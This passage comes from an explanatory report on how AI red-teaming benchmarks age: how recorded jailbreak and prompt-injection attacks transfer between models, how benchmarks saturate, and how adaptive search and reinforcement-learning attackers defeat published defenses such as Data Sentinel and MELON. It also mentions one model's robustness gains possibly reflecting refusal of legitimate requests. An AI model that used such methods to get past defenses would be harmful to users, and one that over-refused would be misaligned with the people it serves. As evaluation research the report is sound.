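Replacing a model judge with fixed rules brings different errors. According to *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a model can check for almost anything but may do so inconsistently. Rules are accurate for the patterns they cover, but they can miss a success that takes an unexpected form or count an unusual refusal as a success. Researchers also haven't settled on one approach. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found six ways of deciding what is harmful across 76 studies that attacked language models, and some studies combined several. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited the scoring, which is safer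 but takes up much of the human time that automation was supposed to save.

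## Why do recorded attack dialogues lose their force?

Recorded attack dialogues usually succeed less often against a new model than against the model they were written for. The new model may be safer, but there are other explanations. The benchmark's makers chose dialogues that worked on a different model, later messages may refer to replies the new model never gave, and the new model's developers may have trained it on the same dialogues. A collection also can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet, so a model that withstands every recorded attack may still fail against a new one.

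### Attacks chosen for another model

Suppose a candidate attack succeeds with probability p against the source model and p′ against a new target. The benchmark's makers try each candidate once on the source model and keep the ones that succeed. On average, the attacks they keep will succeed against the new target at a rate of

E[p′] + Cov(p, p′) / E[p]

The averages include the discarded candidates. The first term is the success rate that unselected attacks would have against the new target. The second term is positive if attacks that work on one model tend to work on the other. If the two models have unrelated weaknesses, this term is zero, and the attacks the makers kept do no better on the new target than the ones they threw away. On the source model itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative, so selection can raise the success rate there but never lower it. The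 gap between the success rates on the source model and the new target grows if the attacker wrote the candidates while reading the source model's replies.

Jain and colleagues measured this gap with Security Arena, the 21-scenario benchmark from the previous section. Its attack agent remembers up to 15 rounds, while the target starts each round afresh. Each scenario gives the target a job, lets the attacker write one piece of text that the target will read, and has a success condition that a program can check. In one, the target decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker writes the rebuttal to the reviews. The attack succeeds if the target accepts a paper whose review scores are too low. In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it. Eleven scenarios involve prompt injection through material such as emails and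 invoices, and six involve leaks of private data.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as attackers and targets in every combination, with five runs per scenario. The attacker succeeded in 108 of the 945 runs. Jain and colleagues then took the 62 successful runs that met a conservative version of the success check and had a complete record of the attacker's messages. They replayed each sequence three times against each of the three models, for a total of 558 trials. Every message went to a fresh session, and a trial ended at the first success.

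The sequences succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) on the model they had originally broken, but in only 44 of 372 trials (11.8%) on the other two models.

| Model the attacks originally broke | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 (12 sequences) | 16/36 (44%) | 5/36 (14%) | 3/36 (8%) |
| GPT-5.4 (12 sequences) | 1/36 (3%) | 25/36 (69%) | 26/36 (72%) |
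| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38 sequences) | 3/114 (3%) | 6/114 (5%) | 84/114 (74%) |

How well attacks transfer depends heavily on which two models are involved and which one the attacks were found against. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked about as well on Gemini as on GPT-5.4 itself, while attacks found against Gemini hardly ever worked on GPT-5.4. Some of these figures come from only 12 sequences, and the 95% interval for the 72% runs from 47% to 94%. The overall difference is much more certain, with intervals of 58–76% on the same model and 7–17% on the others.

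Suppose a company tests its chatbot by replaying such a collection, all of it recorded against other models. At the average transfer rate, the attack would fail in 88% of trials, mostly because the attacks and the model are mismatched. The company could describe the chatbot as 88% robust, but the models in this experiment averaged the same failure rate with no defense beyond their ordinary safety training and general instructions, and a live attack agent had broken all three.

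A third of the trials failed even on the original model. A model's replies vary from run to run, so some of the recorded successes were partly luck. This can mislead an evaluator who collects successful attacks, adds a defense and then replays the attacks. All of them worked when recorded, so a useless defense would seem to cut the attack success rate from 100% to about 67%. The evaluator can avoid this by also replaying the attacks on the undefended model.

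A model's score also depends on how many of the attacks originally succeeded against it. Opus had an attack success rate of 10.8% on all 62 sequences, but 2.7% once Jain and colleagues excluded the ones that had originally broken Opus. Excluding the sequences that had originally broken each model also lowered the rate for GPT-5.4 from 19.4% to 7.3% and for Gemini from 60.8% to 40.3%. A benchmark can therefore understate the robustness of the models attacked to build it and overstate that of other models.

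Researchers had already found this problem in ordinary language tests. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined test sets made harder by using a particular model to filter the questions. The filtered sets could be unfairly hard for other models built on the same pretrained model as the filtering model and distort the ranking.

### When the new target answers differently

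Every message in Security Arena opened a new session, so its replays can't show what happens when a conversation stops making sense. But most attack dialogues take place in a single conversation, and an evaluator can reuse them in two ways.

The first is to send only the attacker's messages. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the recorded messages and r₁, r₂ and so on are the new target's own replies, then

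rₜ = M(qₜ | q₁, r₁, …, qₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

In the example of the shop assistant with the dummy code, the attack agent's third message asked for more detail about a step the assistant had just described. If a new assistant answers the second message without mentioning that step, the third message refers to nothing. A live attacker would ask something else, but a replay sends the recorded message anyway. *SAGE* (2025), which presents a framework for safety tests, notes that static multi-turn tests can produce incoherent conversations for this reason.

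Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, measured how often this happens in ordinary question answering. They took recorded conversations in which one person asks about a text and another answers, and replaced the recorded answers with those of the best model they tested. This made 23% of the recorded questions invalid. In 44% of these cases the question contained a pronoun or phrase that no longer referred to anything, in 39% it no longer fitted the conversation, and in 17% the correct answer had changed. The share of invalid messages could be quite different for attack dialogues. It is probably higher if the attacker wrote each message in response to the last reply, and lower if the attacker planned the messages in advance.

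Early refusals also weaken recorded attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that explicit refusals in the history can make a model more defensive in later turns. A live attacker can go back and try again without the refusal, but a replay keeps it in the history until the end.

Still, many dialogues seem to depend less on continuity than expected. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* that recorded attacker messages often still worked when about half of them were removed and the replies were regenerated. But they reran the messages on the model that the attack had originally broken, so the result shows only that an attack can survive different replies from the same model. A new model's replies may differ much more.

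Average scores may also hide the effect. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed users' messages from ordinary tasks such as coding and mathematics, and replaced all but the last of the model's replies with a bare acknowledgment. Over 2,973 conversations, performance changed by only 0.027 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. But in 64% of 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, replacing a single earlier reply improved the result. Simply regenerating the replies probably explains some of these improvements, but a control on one model suggests that it doesn't explain all of them. If attacks behave similarly, a benchmark's overall ASR could stay almost the same while many individual dialogues switch between success and failure. Those switches matter more than the average to an attacker who needs only one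 dialogue that works.

### Supplying another model's replies

The second way to reuse a dialogue is to give the new target the whole recorded conversation, including the source model's replies s₁, s₂ and so on, and ask only for the next reply:

rₜ = M(qₜ | q₁, s₁, …, qₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

Including the source model's replies in the replayed dialogue keeps the conversation coherent and requires only one new reply per dialogue, but it starts the new target from a position it might never have reached. If the source model complied at the third message, the new target has to answer the fourth with that compliance in its history, as if it were its own. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) suggests that such earlier compliance makes further compliance more likely. A supplied history can also bypass a filter or monitor that would have ended the conversation at the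 second message. Both effects make the target look weaker than it is.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) shows how much the effect of a recorded history can vary between models. In each of 100 scenarios, 17 models saw a log of three harmful actions, which none of them had taken, and chose the next action from two safe and two harmful options. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful action in 76% of the scenarios, or 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options. When the log showed safe actions and the instructions told it to stay consistent with them, it chose a harmful action in only 4%. After the harmful log, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose a harmful action under neutral instructions, but did so more than 90% of the time when told to stay consistent with the log.

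These were agents' decisions rather than chatbot conversations, and the models ran with extended reasoning turned off where the provider allowed it. But if attack dialogues work similarly, supplying a compliant history would barely change one model's score but make another's much worse.

*CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how well models call software functions during a conversation, warns that supplying correct earlier replies can also artificially raise a model's scores on later turns, because the model can imitate them. By the same logic, a history full of another model's refusals could make a chatbot look safer than it is.

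Recorded dialogues can also change how systems rank. In the question-answering study by Li, Gao and colleagues, a system called GraphFlow scored higher than a simpler one called BERT (64.9 against 63.2) when the history contained the recorded human answers. But people who talked to both systems found BERT slightly more accurate overall, at 82.6% against 81.0%. In this case, sending only the recorded questions and keeping each system's own answers in the history gave the same ranking as people did, even though some of the questions were invalid.

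A supplied history is a realistic test when the attacker can write the model's side of the conversation, for instance through an API that accepts past replies from the caller or by forging earlier turns through prompt injection. A person typing into an ordinary chat website can't do this, so a high ASR from supplied histories may greatly exaggerate what that person could achieve.

### Training on the published attacks

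Once a collection of attack dialogues is public, developers can train on it. This is sensible, since anyone can send the published messages. But a model's resistance to attacks it was trained on is weak evidence that it can resist others, and outsiders usually can't tell what a company trained on.

The clearest signs of this come from tests of filters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from older sources, mostly public jailbreak collections, and 145 new ones. The filter with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the new ones. Another filter's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that part of the drop occurred because training data included the public prompts. But the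 new prompts were also subtler, and about half presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. The experiment can't separate the effect of familiarity with the old prompts from that of the new prompts' difficulty.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One widely used filter had a perfect F1 score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, on a test set that overlapped with public data. It scored zero on 200 prompts published after its release. The paper treats this as evidence of memorization. Memorization may be part of the explanation, but the newer prompts came from JailbreakBench, a collection of plain requests, some harmful and some harmless. A filter that had learned to spot the wording of attacks could miss plain harmful requests without having memorized anything. Either way, the perfect score did not show how well the filter would perform on other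 material.

Public test prompts can also soon stop being new to the filters they are used to test. *GuardNet* uses JailbreakBench as unseen material, but Young counts it among the public collections that filters may have trained on.

### Attacks that nobody has recorded

A benchmark could avoid all of these problems and still miss an attack that works. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, for example, standard attacks had little effect on a commercial model that grades text, but newly optimized ones succeeded.

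Jain and colleagues' results show how much a collection of attacks depends on which model made them. As an attacker, Opus succeeded in 53 of its 315 runs and GPT-5.4 in only 17. Yet in a scenario where the attacker tries to get free goods from a merchant in a game, Opus failed in all 15 runs while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 8. A collection of only the stronger attacker's successes would have contained no attack for that scenario. Opus did find one in 10 of 45 runs in a later experiment, so its earlier failures didn't mean it couldn't.

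Against each target, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as the best single attacker, but they used three times as many runs. Messages count as distinct if their wording differs at all, so the count overstates the number of different ideas. An automated comparison of meaning also found little similarity between the attack texts and those in six existing collections. This is only weak evidence of new methods, because the collections involve different tasks and their texts would differ anyway.

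### Which recorded attacks age slowest

The largest test of transfer used attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition in which people tried to divert AI agents from their users' tasks. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. They reran each attack once on each of the 13 competition models and on two others. Each attack was a single injected text, so broken continuity did not affect these results either.

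Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in the competition, and the 44 attacks that had broken it succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 12% to 69% of the time on other models. Attacks rarely transferred from weaker models to more robust ones. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus and 1% worked on Sonnet, although 25% to 64% worked on other vulnerable models.

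*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, emphasizes the same asymmetry. The selection formula may explain this. For a robust model, the average success rate E[p] is small, so dividing by it can make the second term large. An attack that gets past a model that stops almost every attack is probably unusually good.

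This suggests that as models improve, attacks on weak models will fail first and attacks on the most robust models will stay useful longest. Most collections contain far more attacks on weak models, because those models are easier to break. In the Arena collection, only 44 attacks (1.6%) were on Opus, while about 70% were on the seven models outside the Claude, GPT and Grok families, which were generally less robust than the models in those families. The overall ASR on such a collection can therefore fall almost to zero while a small group of attacks still works on nearly every model.

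The ASR of Google's models on this collection fell from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. Selection explains some of this drop, because 344 of the attacks had been chosen for breaking the older model and none for breaking the newer one. But those 344 attacks can account for at most 13 of the 29 percentage points. The rest suggests that the newer model resists these attacks better, either because it is more robust in general or because it was trained on similar attacks.

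The evidence about robust source models comes from a small sample of 44 attacks, each rerun only once per model. People broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and those 13 may be the ones where every model is easier to break. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, which would make transfer look more common.

Security Arena contains a counterexample, too. Attackers broke Opus 4.6 least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, but the sequences that had broken Opus worked on Gemini in only 3 of 36 trials. This is probably because Opus had a weakness of its own. It revealed the previous user's password in 9 of 15 runs, compared with 1 of 15 for each of the other models. An attack that breaks a robust model will transfer only if other models share the weakness it exploits. Benchmark makers who want attacks that last would probably do better to keep those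 that have worked on several unrelated models, including at least one that is robust.

But those are also the attacks developers most want to train against, so publishing them could quickly make them useless for testing. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, tries to prevent this by keeping most of them private. According to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), AI companies receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models to improve their defenses, while some attacks are held out for future tests. The public gets 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and failed on every closed model in the reruns. Replaying them on one of those closed models should therefore give an ASR close to zero, however vulnerable the model is.

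## Which safety benchmarks have already saturated?

A benchmark has saturated when scores are so close to the limit that it no longer separates one system from another. On a security test the limit is usually an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but a test can also saturate at the other end if its attacks work on nearly every model. Ulurmak and Kurban stress that no fixed score marks saturation, because it depends on the models being compared, the test procedure and the uncertainty in the results. They cite an analysis of 60 general benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. The share was only modestly higher among benchmarks more than five years old (54.5%) than among those less than two years old (42.9%).

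When attack success rates are close to zero, a test needs many cases to tell systems apart. Suppose two chatbots have true attack success rates of 1% and 2%, and an evaluator replays 500 attack dialogues against each. The attacks will succeed about 5 and 10 times, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 percentage points, so the evaluator can't reliably tell which chatbot is better. A one-point gap would need about 1,100 dialogues per chatbot to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The judge also mistakes some harmless replies for successful attacks, which keeps scores above zero even for chatbots that never fail.

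### Three causes of a falling score

ASR can fall for three main reasons: newer systems resist the attacks better, developers trained on the attacks or similar ones, or the attacks no longer fit the target. We can't tell which from the score alone, and only better resistance is a reason to expect the next attacker to fail.

An evaluator needs evidence beyond the score to tell these explanations apart:

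| Check | If systems resist better | If attacks leaked into training | If attacks no longer fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reword the old attacks | They still fail | They succeed more often | They still fail |
| Write new attacks against this target | They mostly fail | They succeed more often | They succeed more often |
| Read the failed conversations | The target declines a coherent request | The target declines a coherent request | Later messages refer to things the target never said |

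None of these checks is decisive, and the causes can combine. New attacks may be harder than the old ones, as in Young's test of filters.

A low attack success rate can also come from a judge that misses successful attacks, or from a model that refuses nearly everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that some of the higher robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, the company's cheapest GPT-6 model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Evaluators can catch the first problem by grading some replies by hand, and the second by also sending harmless requests.

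### The life of Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks

By 2024 several defenses had brought attack success rates close to zero on HarmBench, a standard collection of forbidden behaviors, against automated attacks that mostly used a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li et al.) tested four defenses, all applied to the same small Llama model, by having skilled, experienced people try to elicit 240 of those behaviors through an ordinary chat window.

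Each attacker had up to 30 minutes and saw nobody else's attempts. If the first attacker succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. GPT-4o then checked every jailbreak that the human reviewers had approved.

| Defense | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
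| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

CYGNET looked more robust than RR under automated attack, but human attackers broke it more often, though CYGNET's automated results come from its developers' own paper, which used a different setup. Automated attacks had success rates near zero against three of the four defenses, so they were a poor guide to which defenses would withstand human attackers.

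The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from using several turns, because the human attackers also had their own judgment and up to three of them could try each behavior. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the human and automated rates. But successful attacks took only 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

Li and colleagues compiled successful jailbreak conversations into a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), with 537 dialogues and 2,912 attacker messages, about five per dialogue. Some of the attacks target a model from which researchers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled information before releasing the dataset.

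In 2026 Song and colleagues ran the frozen dialogues once each against newer models, mostly from 2025, and had two models judge the replies:

| Target | ASR according to Llama Guard | ASR according to GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.7% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.1% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.2% | 70.1% |
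| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5 | 8.7% | 42.2% |

Two of these figures, 4.8% for the DeepSeek model and 8.7% for GPT-5, look like saturation. The 4.8% is probably too low because of judging errors. When people graded a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies to another benchmark, the GPT judge's grades matched theirs only 13% of the time, and all of its errors were successful attacks that it had missed.

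Llama Guard's 8.7% ASR for GPT-5 may also be too low. In the same exercise, it labeled 21% of GPT-4.1 mini's replies as failed attacks when people judged them successful, and it made no errors in the other direction. If it misses successes at a similar rate on GPT-5, the true ASR is well above 8.7% and MHJ had not saturated on that model. Results on three other multi-turn benchmarks also depend heavily on the judge. Their ASR on GPT-5 is 1% or less with Llama Guard and between 43% and 52% with GPT-4o-mini.

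MHJ works much less well on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.1 mini, with a drop of 32 percentage points according to one judge and 28 according to the other. The cause could be that GPT-5 is a newer and stronger model, that the dialogues have been public since 2024, or that people wrote them while reading replies from small Llama models. Asking human attackers to revise the failed dialogues against GPT-5 would help separate these explanations. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so its score is weak evidence about the models people use now.

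Song and colleagues tested the MHJ dialogues against several closed models, kept those that still worked often enough, and used them in the starting set for a newer benchmark, MultiBreak.

### What OpenAI filtered and dropped

The clearest statements about saturation come from OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI introduced "Production Benchmarks" because its "Standard" tests of whether models produce forbidden content had become relatively saturated. According to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the new benchmarks contain conversations representative of difficult cases from real use, built around cases that its existing models handled badly. This leaves room for measurable improvement, but the error rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, and a new model may score better partly because the cases were chosen for being hard for older models.

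The same document describes a change to StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak test that OpenAI had adapted by inserting known jailbreaks into forbidden requests. OpenAI removed every example on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because the test was otherwise highly saturated. This makes the scores easier to read but adds no information, since the comparison still depends on the same few failures. For example, if two models fail on 4 and 10 of 1,000 examples, removing 900 that both handle safely raises their failure rates from 0.4% and 1% to 4% and 10%.

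In September 2026, OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. One, called Connectors, hides instructions in material that reaches the model through connected services. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Connectors scores rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the smallest GPT-5.6 model scored 99.9%. Scores on the other, a harder test of search and function-calling, rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

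Leakage probably explains part of the rise to 100% in the Connectors scores. In December 2025 OpenAI disclosed that its connector and function-calling tests were splits of the data it used for training, so they did not measure how well a model generalizes to new attacks. If the later Connectors scores came from the same data, the rise mostly shows that the models learned to resist that kind of example.

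Gray Swan tested GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,810 attacks from its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. OpenAI reports an estimated 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, compared with 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates are not directly comparable with the Connectors scores, because the attacker gets 15 attempts instead of one. But they show that GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score didn't mean it could resist prompt injection in general.

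### A fixed set that nearly saturated in one generation

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacker models, and ran it without the filters that protect its products. These are the resulting ASRs, calculated from the refusal rates that OpenAI reports:

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, high risk | 94.2% | 2.7% | 14.2% | 26.2% |
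| Biology, severe | 89.7% | 1.8% | 18.7% | 27.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 78.4% | 5.3% | 10.5% | 23.0% |
| Violence, severe | 51.7% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 41.0% | 8.5% | 20.2% | 12.5% |

The benchmark still separates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, from the smaller GPT-6 models, but it leaves little room to measure improvement over Astra, especially in biology.

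Selection exaggerates the change, since OpenAI designed the prompts to break its earlier models. But direct leakage can't explain most of the change. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. Even if all of Astra's failures in the high-risk biology category were on those prompts, its ASR on them would be only 5.4%. Given GPT-5.6 Sol's high overall ASR, its rate on them must have been at least 88.4%. The drop on these prompts was therefore at least 83 percentage points.

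Astra may still have learned from similar attacks by other attacker models. But OpenAI reports that Astra also improved against live multi-turn attackers quite different from those used in training, which suggests that much of the gain reflects real resistance.

Tests with live attackers can also saturate. OpenAI calls another of its tests saturated, with Astra resisting 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. The attacks in that test come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker from the same program that OpenAI uses to train its models against prompt injection. A model can learn a familiar attacker's methods much as it can learn a published list of attacks.

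### Tests that Anthropic replaced

Developers also retire tests that have not saturated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 introduces a multi-turn test of influence operations, such as running networks of fake accounts. The test replaces an older one because it covers a wider range of behavior, including requests that look like ordinary editing or coding tasks. It has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each and counts partial help as harmful. An unchanged model could therefore score lower on the new test than on the old one. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic updated its multi-turn test of tracking and surveillance to keep up with changing threats and added a multi-turn test on election integrity.

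Anthropic describes one of its evaluations as apparently saturated, but it measures a dangerous ability: how well a model without its safeguards can run an influence campaign. Mythos 5.1 scored in a range that Anthropic associates with higher risk. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because of the saturation and partly because the campaign targeted simulated people.

Its child-safety results show why a single-turn test can be a poor guide to behavior in conversations. Without a system prompt, five recent Claude models gave harmless responses to between 99.9% and 100% of harmful single messages, so that test is nearly saturated. In multi-turn tests, where another Claude model played the user, they behaved appropriately throughout only 84% to 89% of conversations. The multi-turn test doesn't clearly separate these models either, because its scores have margins of error of 3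 to 6 percentage points. Testing more conversations would help, since the scores are still far from 100%.

### MultiBreak and how it may age

MultiBreak, from May 2026, is a fixed set with about 19 times as many dialogues as MHJ. They cover 2,665 distinct forbidden requests, compared with 406 for MHJ by the same count. Song and colleagues accepted a machine-written dialogue if it succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of source model and judge and stayed close to the original request. They measured how evenly the dialogues cover 26 categories of harm with

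D = −(1/log 26) · Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of dialogues in category i. The score is 1 if every category has the same share and 0 if all dialogues belong to one. MultiBreak scores 0.94 and MHJ 0.81. This measures variety of subject, not of method, so a set of dialogues that all used one approach could still get a perfect score.

MultiBreak is far from saturated at the low end of attack success rate (ASR). On the five models in the main comparison, ASR on a single attempt ranges from 68% to 83% as judged by Llama Guard and from 27% to 80% as judged by GPT-4o-mini. With ten attempts, the ranges narrow to 88–97% and 78–96%. On weaker models, allowing retries therefore brings ASR close to its upper limit, where it again does little to show which model is safer.

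It may hold up better than MHJ in one respect. The attack-writing models generated each dialogue in full without a target's replies, so the messages depend less on a particular model's responses. But some of the published examples still refer to details that an earlier reply was supposed to contain, and a model that refuses early won't have provided them.

A greater weakness of MultiBreak is that its source models were small open models. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attacks on weak models rarely transferred to the most robust ones. MultiBreak's attacks did transfer well to GPT-4.1 mini, but that is a small model from early 2025. Two published defenses already cut MultiBreak's attack success rate substantially, one of them from 71% to 19% on GPT-4.1 mini.

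The selection process also favored requests that current models allow. High-risk advice, such as medical and financial guidance, made up 8% of the original requests but 25% of the finished dialogues, while fraud fell from 20% to 9%. Song and colleagues attribute such shifts partly to how strongly safety training suppresses each category. If developers tighten their models' rules on advice, a quarter of the dialogues could become much less effective at once, even if the developers never train on them.

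The results for GPT-5 suggest that the method may stay useful longer than the stored attacks. For that test, Song and colleagues made 880 new dialogues instead of using the main collection. They ran the process again with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as the source model. According to Llama Guard, the new dialogues succeeded 32.4% of the time on GPT-5, nearly four times as often as the dialogues from MHJ.

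## How far do defense scores fall under adaptive attack?

Even the new dialogues that worked better against GPT-5 came from attacks on another model. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 attacked the defended systems themselves and compared the results with static scores. The attack success rate (ASR) rose in all four. The smallest increase averaged about 12 percentage points, and the largest was from 1% to 99%. But most of these tests dealt with prompt injection and gave the attacker one piece of text per attempt, so they provide only indirect evidence about conversations.

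### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The largest of the four studies is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026. They attacked twelve published defenses. Most of the developers had reported ASRs near zero.

| Kind of defense | Examples | How it works | Attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Marks outside text, repeats the user's request after it, or adds protective wording | Search and people; gradients and reinforcement learning for RPO |
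| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to break off harmful answers or to ignore injected instructions | Reinforcement learning; search and people for MetaSecAlign |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Blocks text that a separate classifier flags | Search and people |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Runs a hidden test that an injection should disturb | Reinforcement learning for Data Sentinel; search and people for MELON |

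RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten prompt injection.

The gradient attack was GCG, the string search described earlier, which the researchers used only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training writes a candidate, receives the target's output and a score, and revises the candidate over five rounds. This runs in 32 separate sessions per case, and training then shifts the model toward the highest-scoring candidates. The model also receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense, so it can tailor its attacks to that defense.

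The search attack is more general. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, producing eight new versions at a time. A second model comments on each result and grades it from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied pool of promising candidates and can query the target up to 800 times per case.

### Static scores and search scores

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant works with simulated email, calendars, travel bookings and chat. An attack succeeds if the assistant carries out a task that the attacker hid in something it read. AgentDojo comes only with static attacks, and the static figures below are for one that uses a fixed template. Each cell shows the static ASR followed by the search attack's ASR, except in the last column, which shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini completed with the defense in place.

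| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MetaSecAlign | GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 30% → 100% | 5% → 96% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 4% → 99% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 4% → 95% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 4% → 82% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
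| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 6% → 94% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 84% | 0% → 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 64% | 0% → 49% | 39% |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions. Because it is itself a defense, every row in its column except the first combines two defenses. Its reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2% under static attacks, and the search attack raised it to 96%.

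Spotlighting probably contributed little to the 1% ASR that jumped to 99%, so the jump is not clear evidence that a strong defense collapsed. MetaSecAlign without Spotlighting was already at 5%, and on Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static ASR only from 30% to 28%.

On GPT-5 Mini, the static test gave a 0% attack success rate in every row, including the one with no added defense, where the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the static results could not have told whether any of the seven defenses had any effect.

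PIGuard and MELON held up best on Gemini, but PIGuard let through 71% of the attacks, and Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place. On Llama 3.3 70B, MELON let through 76% of the attacks, and 95% once the attacker knew its design.

The programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) concluded in *New prompt injection papers* that static example attacks are "almost useless" for evaluating these defenses. That seems right about the level of the scores, but less so about how they rank the defenses. On Gemini, the two defenses with a static ASR of 0% also had the lowest ASR under search, and the undefended model was worst on both measures. So a static test that hasn't saturated may still help a developer choose between defenses, even if it is almost useless for predicting how often an attacker will get through.

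The reinforcement-learning attacks produced equally large changes on other benchmarks. They succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench and in every case the researchers tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel has the model repeat a secret key while it reads untrusted text, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of injection. The attacker therefore had to get the model to repeat the key and still do the attacker's task instead of the user's. The attacks achieved this, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defense.

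### The contest

The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They faced 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks, ten models and five defenses. After submitting a piece of text, a contestant could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions, then try again. Nobody told the contestants which model they were attacking or whether a defense was in place. Longer texts earned fewer points, which gave contestants a reason to keep refining an attack after it first worked.

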